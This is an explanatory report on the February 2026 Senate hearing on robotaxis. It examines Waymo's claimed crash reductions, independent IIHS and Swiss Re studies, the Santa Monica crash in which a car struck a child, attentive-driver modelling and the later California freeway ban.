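# The February 2026 Senate Hearing on Self-Driving Cars: Waymo's Safety Record and Its Remote Assistants Abroad

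## The hearing and the terms needed to follow it

On February 4, 2026, the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held a hearing on self-driving cars. Executives of Waymo and Tesla told the senators that their cars are safe and asked Congress for national rules. Both companies run robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver in control. Under questioning, Waymo's chief safety officer said that some of the people who advise its cars from a distance work in the Philippines. The argument over that answer continued after the hearing.

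Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the hearing and titled it "Hit the Road, Mac". The committee's ranking member (its senior minority-party member) was Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State. In the official notice, *Hit the Road, Mac* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), Cruz complained that "a confusing mix of federal and state laws" made it harder to bring safer cars to market.

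Four witnesses testified. Mauricio Peña is Waymo's chief safety officer and sits on the internal board that approves its software updates. Lars Moravy is Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering. Jeff Farrah heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Waymo but not Tesla. Bryant Walker Smith, an associate professor of law at the University of South Carolina, was the only witness from outside the industry, and he spent much of his time arguing for leaving power with states and cities.

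The hearing's date was tied to the renewal of the surface transportation law, the multi-year act that pays for roads and transit, which was due in 2026. Legislators like to attach other measures to such a bill because Congress can hardly let the road money lapse. In his opening statement, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*, the chairman called the renewal "the moment for Congress to act". Peña, Farrah and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, wanted the same thing. Cantwell (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, was less sure that a self-driving law belonged in that bill. A House committee had already gone over draft legislation in mid-January.

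Waymo also faced open federal investigations. In January, one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that a federal investigation followed. Waymo cars had also passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Cruz asked Peña about both. Investors still backed the company, which had announced $16 billion in new funding only days before the hearing.

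*Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, a detailed account by the Eno Center for Transportation, a transport policy institute, describes support for the industry in both parties, mixed with worry about jobs, privacy, hacking and the shrinking federal workforce. Molla wrote in *Tesla falls after senators voice skepticism about FSD and lack of lidar* that Tesla seemed to face more criticism than Waymo did.

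### The two services, then and now

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. At the time of the hearing it sold rides in six metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) reports more than 400,000 rides a week and nearly 200 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. The fleet had about 3,000 cars, so each car averaged roughly 19 rides a day.

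The service has grown since. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it reached 14 cities in September 2026 with the opening of Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that it had passed 270 million driverless miles by the end of June and was giving more than half a million rides a week by mid-November. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October and cited a report, based on people familiar with the plans, that Waymo wants 8,000 by the end of 2026.

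The number of cities has thus more than doubled while weekly rides have grown by perhaps a quarter, partly because Waymo lets riders into a new city gradually. Most of the business is still in California, where state data show 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, adds that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. Totals of driverless miles therefore include many miles driven with nobody in the car.

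Tesla's newer service started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a safety monitor on board, an employee who watches the car and can step in. *Tesla to Senate* (2026), from Tesla North, a site that follows the company closely, dates the first Austin rides without a Tesla employee in the car to late 2025. At the time of the hearing, the service without monitors was therefore at most a few months old and ran in one city. Moravy's written testimony includes no fleet size or mileage for it.

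The service has since spread through Texas and Florida. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists seven cities where Tesla ran cars without monitors in early November: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (闫, 2026), published the same day, reports eight cities in Texas, Florida and California. The difference is presumably a Californian service that still has a person on board. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) cites a crowd-sourced tracker's count of more than 1,300 vehicles, including the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

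On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles without explaining what it had counted. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that on September 3 the company claimed one million miles with no monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July. To add nine million such miles in three months, the fleet would have had to drive about 100,000 miles a day, or some 77 miles for each of 1,300 cars. A busy taxi can drive that far, but the fleet was probably smaller in September and some cars still seem to carry monitors, so the new total more likely combines miles driven with and without a monitor. Even taken at face value, it is less than 4 percent of Waymo's total.

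### Who or what is driving

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human. The ADS takes the place of the driver and is distinct from the car itself. Waymo calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. The company buys cars from manufacturers, including a Jaguar model made in Austria, and fits them with its own sensors and computers at a plant in Mesa, Arizona.

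An ADS performs the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. If a ball rolls out between two parked cars, the task includes seeing it, guessing that a child may follow, braking, and checking the mirror before moving over. The task does not include deciding to go to the supermarket, or a passenger telling the driver that the next street is closed. Much of the later dispute about Waymo's remote staff is over whether their work is closer to the passenger's role or the driver's.

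Engineers classify automated cars by how much of this task the machine takes over, and for how long. They usually use a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Farrah (2026) described the scale to the committee in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*. Two of its levels matter most here.

At Level 2, a human must supervise at all times. For example, a car may keep to its lane on the highway and hold its distance from the truck ahead. Even if the car seems to be driving itself, the driver must watch the road so she can brake if the truck stops short and the car does not react. Level 2 equipment is sold in ordinary cars today, and it does not count as an ADS on the SAE scale.

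At Level 4, the system drives alone within set conditions, and the person in the car can go to sleep. Smith told the senators that police and firefighters are now waking passengers in the back of robotaxis, which is a nuisance to them but not a case of dangerous driving. Engineers call the set conditions the operational design domain, which covers certain streets, certain weather, and perhaps certain hours. A Level 4 car that meets something it cannot handle must be able to bring itself to a reasonably safe stop without waiting for a human to take the wheel. Level 5 would remove the conditions. A Level 3 car drives itself but may call on the human in specific situations. Peters complained that neither Congress nor the federal regulator had written a dedicated framework for Level 3.

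Tesla uses almost the same name for both kinds of system. Moravy (2026), in *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, distinguished Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system for people who own a Tesla, from Full Self-Driving (Unsupervised), the Level 4 system in its robotaxis. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that calling a Level 2 product "full self-driving" misleads buyers, and Cantwell made a similar complaint about Tesla's older name, Autopilot. Readers need to know which of the two systems a Tesla statistic covers before they can interpret it.

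The word "driverless" is in dispute. Farrah uses "autonomous vehicle" only for Levels 4 and 5, reasoning that no human supervises such a car. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) answered that these cars do have drivers, because the companies drive them "through a combination of their machine agents and their human agents". The SAE scale describes the engineering better, but Smith's usage makes it clear that the company should get the ticket when a robotaxi runs a red light, and it leads naturally to questions about the people the company employs to help the machine.

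### NHTSA, the NTSB and the states

Two federal agencies and the states have different powers over these cars. If an ordinary car's brakes fail because of a bad part, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the US Department of Transportation, can investigate the part and require the manufacturer to recall every car that has it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate a crash that the part caused and publish its findings, with recommendations that neither the manufacturer nor NHTSA has to accept. The state registers the car and licenses the driver, and it can order either off the road.

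NHTSA also writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding rules on how vehicles are built. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the standards. NHTSA does not approve new models before sale, but it looks for defects afterwards. The same system applies to automated cars, but no federal standard deals specifically with how well an ADS must drive, and the companies wanted Congress to fill that gap.

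An ADS also makes it harder to separate the vehicle, which NHTSA regulates, from its operation, which the states mostly regulate. Smith gave the example of a car with an unbelted passenger. Under federal law the car is not necessarily defective, and a human who drives off anyway is at fault. But an ADS that sets off in a car that should not be moving could itself be defective, which would make it a matter for NHTSA. This would add to the agency's workload, and Cantwell doubted that it could cope. She said that it had lost 25 percent of its employees, that its automation office had been down to four people at one point in 2025, and that it had opened 41 percent fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024.

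The states have moved faster, and by Farrah's count 26 of them have laws on the deployment of automated vehicles, but these laws differ. In *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), a transcript of the hearing, Cruz says companies can run driverless cars commercially in Texas, Arizona and California, while New York, Massachusetts and Vermont require a driver to be present.

Nine months after the hearing, California showed how quickly a state can act. In November 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in which they had entered active construction zones. The department found that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to its statement, quoted in Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. The order applied only in California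 and did not cover city streets, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide, as CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported on November 18. A national law of the kind discussed in February might preserve or reduce that state power, depending on its wording.

The hearing left its main questions in dispute. Peña said that Waymo's cars are ten times less likely than human drivers to be in a serious-injury crash, and that in Santa Monica the car did better than an attentive person would have. Both claims rest on Waymo's own analysis. Markey and Peña disagreed about how much the cars depend on remote assistants, and about whether it matters that some of them work across the Pacific. The hearing also left open what a company should have to prove before its cars go on the road, how much authority the states should keep, whether an injured passenger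 can sue, and whether China will set the world's rules if Congress does nothing.

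## Waymo's claim of ten times fewer serious-injury crashes

Peña told the senators that Waymo's cars, by the company's count, had 10 times fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. The company also counted 12 times fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, 5 times fewer in which an airbag went off, and 5 times fewer with any injury. "Ten times fewer" means 90 percent fewer.

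The figures cover Waymo's first 127 million driverless miles and match those on its Safety Impact hub, a public web page that the company updates every few months. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates that version of the hub to December 2025, with data through September. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles by the time of the hearing, so the figures left out more than a third of them.

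### How Waymo makes the comparison

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. To compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, Waymo needs the crashes and miles of both its own cars and human drivers nearby. Its own miles are the easiest to count because the company logs every mile its cars drive with no human driver.

The crash data behind Waymo's claim come from reports to NHTSA, whose Standing General Order requires companies that run automated cars to report their crashes. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any physical contact. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such bumps to the police, so comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would make Waymo look far worse than it is. Waymo therefore concentrates on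 injuries and airbag deployments, which both kinds of record capture fairly well.

Waymo counts a crash if anyone was hurt, including a pedestrian or someone in another car, no matter who was at fault. For the serious-injury category, it requests the police report and counts the crash only if the officer coded someone as incapacitated or killed. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. It also leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked, since police databases don't count parked vehicles either.

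For the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers use police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where the company operates, limited to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

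The researchers also adjust for where the cars drive, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones and a taxi service goes where its customers are. They divide each city into small cells and weight the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

The last adjustment is for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo assumes that 100 took place for every 68 in police records. This raises the human injury rate by 47 percent. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes at 127 million miles would be about 73 percent instead of 81, so the claim does not depend on it. Waymo does not adjust the serious-injury and airbag rates this way, which if anything favors the human drivers.

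The method has been peer reviewed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, a team of mostly Waymo researchers, published an early version in 2024 using only 7.14 million driverless miles. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85 percent fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. A 2025 paper extended the work to 56.7 million miles and broke the crashes down by type. Waymo also publishes its mileage and the federal report number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

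### From three crashes to ten times fewer

Readers can recalculate the serious-injury figure from the rates and mileages on Waymo's hub. For each city, multiplying the human rate by Waymo's miles gives the number of serious crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, and multiplying Waymo's rate by the same miles gives the number its cars had.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human serious-injury crashes per million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
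|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 56.5 | 0.12 | 7 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 38.8 | 0.47 | 18 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 25.5 | 0.14 | 4 | 0 |
| Austin | 6.3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 127.2 | 0.23 | 30 | 3 |

Three crashes against 30 is one tenth, or 90 percent fewer. The claim that Peña put to the Senate thus rests on three events.

A count that small could easily have been different by chance. A fleet that averages eight serious crashes over that distance will sometimes have only three. Statisticians account for this with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of averages that fit the count reasonably well. If crashes happen independently of one another, a count of 3 fits any average from about 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo's true reduction could be anywhere from 70 to 98 percent. In Peña's terms, human drivers have between 3 and nearly 50 times as many serious crashes, with 10 as the best single estimate.

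The same calculation for all four claims gives the following ranges, taking the human benchmark as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.23 | 90% | 70–98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.40 | 92% | 80–98% |
| Airbag deployment | 0.31 | 1.66 | 82% | 75–87% |
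| Any injury | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81% | 77–85% |

The fivefold claims are much firmer than the tenfold one because they are based on about 94 injury crashes instead of 3. But even at the unfavorable end of the range, the cars had less than a third as many serious crashes as the benchmark.

### What another 144 million miles added

By the end of June 2026 the hub covered 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in about 182 injury crashes, 82 percent fewer than the 1,023 the benchmark predicted, which was almost the same reduction as before. Between September 2025 and June 2026, while the service was growing quickly, the rate was about 0.61 injury crashes per million miles, down from 0.74 over the first 127 million miles.

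The serious-injury figure improved more. Waymo reported a reduction of 92 percent through December 2025, 94 percent through March 2026 and 95 percent through June. Each figure implies three serious crashes. The number expected for human drivers rose from 30 to 58 while Waymo's count stayed the same, so the claim could now be "nearly 20 times fewer".

Some of that improvement may be temporary. When Waymo cannot get the police report in time, it marks the crash "unknown" and does not count it as serious, so late reports can make the latest count too low. But even if ten more crashes turned out to be serious, Waymo would have 13 against 58, which is still 78 percent fewer.

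### Whether the human benchmark is fair

The benchmark includes all drivers, including drunk drivers, teenagers, people looking at their phones and people in 20-year-old cars. Waymo defends this by saying that it wants to know how its cars change the status quo, and those are the drivers its cars would replace. The comparison is sensible for a city deciding whether to welcome robotaxis, but less useful to a careful, sober driver who wants to know whether she would be safer riding in a Waymo. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

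The result also depends a good deal on the estimated human crash rate in San Francisco. The city accounted for less than a third of Waymo's miles in the table above but 18 of the 30 expected crashes, because its human crash rate is about four times that of Phoenix. If the true rate were half the estimate, the expected total would fall to 21 and Waymo's advantage would fall from tenfold to sevenfold.

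The method cannot match some driving conditions. Its traffic estimates are yearly averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the hour of the day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's true advantage is larger. None of the cities in the data gets much snow, so the results may not apply to Denver, where Waymo has now opened.

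Newer cities are mostly absent as well. The five areas on the hub (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta) account for all 271.3 million miles, so Miami contributes none. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) cited Atlanta as proof that its record carries over to new places. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the 5.4 million miles Waymo drove there, and Waymo had none. This is weak evidence by itself, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have had none about 30 percent of the time. The injury figures are better evidence, since by the end of June Waymo's cars in Atlanta had been in about 7 injury crashes, compared with 56 expected under the benchmark.

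Empty cars also complicate the comparison. A robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes in the federal reports involved an empty car. In a subset matched with police-reported crashes of human-driven cars, 28 percent of the driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent of the human-driven ones. The share was 44 percent for driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in severity.

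By a rough estimate, if all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those with a passenger aboard, its injury rate would be about 1.04 per million miles instead of 0.67, and the reduction would be about 72 percent instead of 82. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes are also down by 82 percent. This suggests that empty seats explain only a modest part of the reduction.

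The empty miles matter in another way, which the airbag figures do not address. Because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, someone who gives up a five-mile drive in her own car may add close to ten miles of robotaxi driving. Per passenger mile, Waymo would have around 1.3 injury crashes per million, against 3.8 for human drivers. The cars would still come out well ahead, but by a factor of nearly three instead of more than five. (Human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers, so a comparison with them would be kinder to Waymo.)

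### The Swiss Re study of insurance claims

Peña also cited a study with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. The study counted insurance claims instead of crashes over Waymo's first 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers would have had.

The data were third-party liability claims, in which someone demands payment from the driver who allegedly caused the harm. If a car hits a stationary robotaxi from behind, the claim normally goes to that car's insurer and does not count against Waymo. The study therefore comes closer to measuring fault than the hub does, and it does not depend on whether anyone called the police. An earlier study by the same partners covered 3.8 million miles and used a human baseline matched by zip code. It found 76 percent fewer property damage claims and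 no injury claims against Waymo.

The larger study also compared Waymo with human drivers in newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. The reductions against these drivers were 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injury, so Waymo's advantage evidently does not come from driving newer cars.

Swiss Re's involvement makes the work more independent of Waymo, but not fully independent, because three of the earlier study's six authors also co-wrote Waymo's own crash papers. The 25.3 million miles are also only about a fifth of the mileage behind Peña's claims to the Senate.

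### What independent researchers found

In its *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee* (2026), written for the hearing, the consumer group Consumer Reports objected to companies being allowed to "grade their own homework" and asked for independent verification. Some came five months later, when Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers.

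Their method differed from Waymo's. The researchers took federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and read the description of each remaining incident. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents, including one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. For the rest, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They judged that 22 percent of the crashes definitely or possibly met this test.

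IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a resulting sample of 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost exactly the figure Peña gave. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

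The fivefold claim about injury crashes therefore has good outside support, but the tenfold claim about serious injuries lacks the same support because 50 million miles produce too few serious-injury crashes for a separate test.

The results also varied by city. Carrier Management (2026) lists reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is surprising because Waymo's hub shows its biggest reductions in injury crashes there, at around 90 percent.

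Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistency in which crashes people report to the police. The choice of benchmark probably matters too. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urbanized area, including the suburbs, and did not weight the human crash rate toward the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo did much of its Bay Area driving in those years in the dense city, so the benchmark was likely too low. If so, the 35 percent figure understates Waymo's advantage.

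The results by crash type are more consistent across studies. According to Waymo's hub, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. This difference makes sense because a robotaxi has more control over its distance from the car in front than over the driver behind.

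Jang arrived at a similar picture by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, as did crashes in which one car turns across another's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another car, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers. This comparison cannot establish how often driverless cars crash, but it does not depend on Waymo's mileage or benchmark, and its results fit the company's claims.

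All of this work relies on the companies' own reports. Jang found 26 crashes where the coded point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given the companies' descriptions of the same crashes produced the same result for only 7, apparently because the wording led it to classify the automated car as the one struck. Human readers may be less influenced by wording, but Teoh and colleagues worked from the same kind of description. They also took their mileage from Waymo. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that publishes driverless mileage, so nobody can yet run the same test on Tesla, whose safety figures measure something else.

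### Why the data cannot settle the question of deaths

Road deaths came up throughout the hearing, and Peña's testimony mentions the 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. His statistics do not show how Waymo affects that number. The serious-injury category includes deaths, but Waymo publishes no separate death rate because its cars have not driven enough miles to calculate a reliable one.

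*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American death rate as roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, human drivers would cause between 1.4 and 1.8 deaths in 127 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would get through that distance without a single death about one time in five. (The national rate is only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads.)

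So few deaths are expected that a single crash can reverse the result. If human drivers would average 1.6 deaths over the same distance, a fleet with no deaths looks 100 percent safer, a fleet with one looks 38 percent safer, and a fleet with two looks 25 percent more dangerous. IIHS found no fatal crashes in the federal reports through 2024, but human drivers would have caused fewer than one death on average over the 50 million miles in its study.

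Over 271 million miles, the expected number of deaths for human drivers is between 3.0 and 3.8. Driving that far without a death would be just enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a fleet had a lower death rate than human drivers. To show a rate ten times lower, the fleet would have to drive more than 2 billion miles without a death, which would take about ten years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June.

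The evidence on fatal crashes is so far indirect. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with the Waymo Driver. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's system also eliminates drunk driving and deliberate speeding, and a large share of fatal crashes involve alcohol or speeding. It would be surprising if cars with 80 percent fewer injury crashes killed as many people as human drivers do. But the simulation is Waymo's own, and it covers crashes that humans got into, not new kinds that a machine might cause.

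### The freeway ban and the November recalls

All the comparisons so far cover only ordinary streets. Waymo leaves freeways out of its benchmark because it has driven too few miles on them, and its driverless cars did not use them in the years that IIHS studied. The construction-zone problems that led to California's freeway ban in November 2026 therefore could not have shown up in either analysis.

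Sataua reported that one car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collision or injury resulted. If so, these episodes add nothing to its crash rate, however dangerous they were for anyone working on the road. The same is true of the times Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin. Consumer Reports asked in its February letter for a national database that would include near misses, hard braking and sudden swerves, which would record at least some of these events.

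Crash rates are best at measuring common dangers, such as a driver who misjudges a gap at an intersection. A robotaxi fleet adds a less familiar danger. Its cars all run much the same software, so a single fault can affect thousands of them at once. The confidence intervals above assume that crashes happen independently, and such a fault would break that assumption. Waymo's statistics also combine every version of its software since the service began, so a new fault might take months to show up in them.

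Waymo issued two safety recalls in November, and one still had no fix at the end of the month, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Because the cars share software, one good update can correct the whole fleet, which is impossible with human drivers. But until a fix exists, every affected car has the same fault, and a good average over 271 million past miles does not make that fault less dangerous.

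## The child struck in Santa Monica and the comparison with an attentive driver

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, twelve days before the hearing, a Waymo with nobody inside struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. When Cruz asked about the crash, Peña said the car had braked sooner than an attentive human would have, and so reduced the harm. Critics reply that a careful human might have been driving more slowly to begin with.

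### The crash on 24th Street

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), preliminary findings released on March 3. The board's investigators had video from a school surveillance camera and from the car.

The Waymo, a Jaguar I-Pace, had just let out a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school on Pearl Street. It turned left onto 24th Street, heading north. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were waiting at the intersection. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went toward the front of her vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo, traveling at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its right headlight, and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the curb.

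The girl came from the car's left, so she had already crossed most of its width when it hit her. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her.

A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came.

The impact speed of "under 6 mph" comes from Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published five days after the crash. Waymo also said there that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph and the braking, but its preliminary findings include neither the impact speed nor the time when braking began.

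Accounts of the street also differ. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB says the Suburban was stopped in an ordinary line of traffic at a stop sign. The police at first put the crash at 7:40 a.m. and reported no injuries, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*. They also said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk, away from the guard. The investigators' final description of the scene matters because double-parked cars and children on the sidewalk would have been a clearer warning to slow down than a line of traffic.

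The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet back, a distance that takes 1.6 seconds to cover at 17 mph. The Waymo, going 17 mph, was well within the 25 mph limit but slightly above the school zone's. It may not have broken the school zone limit, because a car can go from 15 to 17 mph over 40 feet with gentle acceleration.

### An impact at 6 mph or at 14

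Waymo's defense is that, according to its model, a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph.

A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 14 mph has about 5.4 times the energy it has at 6 mph. A falling object reaches 6 mph after dropping about 14 inches and 14 mph after dropping about six and a half feet. The risk of injury does not rise in exact proportion to energy, but if Waymo's figures are right, the girl was much better off being hit at 6 mph than at 14 mph.

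A small difference in reaction time is enough to produce this gap. If both drivers braked at about 0.8 g, a hard stop on dry pavement, the Waymo would have needed to start braking only a quarter of a second before the human. This is easy to believe of a computer, which never looks away and doesn't have to move a foot between pedals. But the comparison is also sensitive to the model, because the two impact speeds would have been the same if a real attentive driver would have reacted a quarter of a second faster than the modeled one.

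### How Waymo models the attentive driver

Waymo's researchers call their model of an attentive human driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is sober and is looking at the danger when it appears. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses the model to test software before release. One part of the model determines when the driver reacts, and another determines how.

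Older models often give drivers a fixed reaction time, such as 1.5 seconds for a sudden intrusion. Real reactions depend on the situation. A driver may take a while to notice that a distant car is slowing, but will respond quickly to a child running into the road. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, therefore start the clock when events begin to depart from what the driver expected. They then measure how long the evidence of danger takes to build up, which they call the ramp-up time. The model is a straight line fitted to the reactions of human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

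response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The modeled driver responds faster when the ramp-up is short. The ramp-up in Santa Monica would presumably count as short, because the girl appeared suddenly between two vehicles. Waymo can also make the modeled driver quicker or slower by changing the intercept, which has much the same effect as choosing a better or worse human driver. In its software tests, Waymo uses a quicker modeled driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

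The comparison favors the human driver in two respects. Once the modeled driver reacts, the simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a real driver would have to choose at once and might choose badly. Real drivers also glance at their phones and mirrors, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human performs at the NIEON level all the time. A driver who was looking at the dashboard when the girl appeared might have hit her at the full 17 mph.

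Waymo had already compared its system with the NIEON model of an attentive driver in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In 16 conflicts that another road user started, the Waymo Driver avoided 12 collisions and the NIEON driver avoided 10, according to *Collision avoidance effectiveness*. The Waymo Driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, and the NIEON driver reduced it by 84 percent. The NIEON driver is therefore a fairly demanding benchmark, and the Waymo Driver's advantage over it was modest.

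### Whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph

The model covers only what Waymo's researchers call the responder role, in which a road user must react to someone else's surprising move. It places a human driver in the Waymo's position, at the Waymo's speed, and estimates how well that driver would react. This is a sensible way to test reflexes, but it leaves out everything the driver might have done before the girl appeared.

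Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated cars, considers this a serious omission. He told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the need for a panic stop by adjusting to the confusion of school drop-off or taking another route. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects more generally to companies treating a crash as nobody's fault because the car could not have stopped in time. A driver may be responsible for having left no room to stop.

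*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of the field, takes "careful" driving to mean noticing risk in good time and "competent" driving to mean handling the car well when trouble comes. NIEON mainly measures competence, but Waymo's researchers know that care matters too. One of their studies of fatal crashes, *Waymo simulated driving behavior*, stresses the "major importance" of driving in ways that avoid conflicts altogether.

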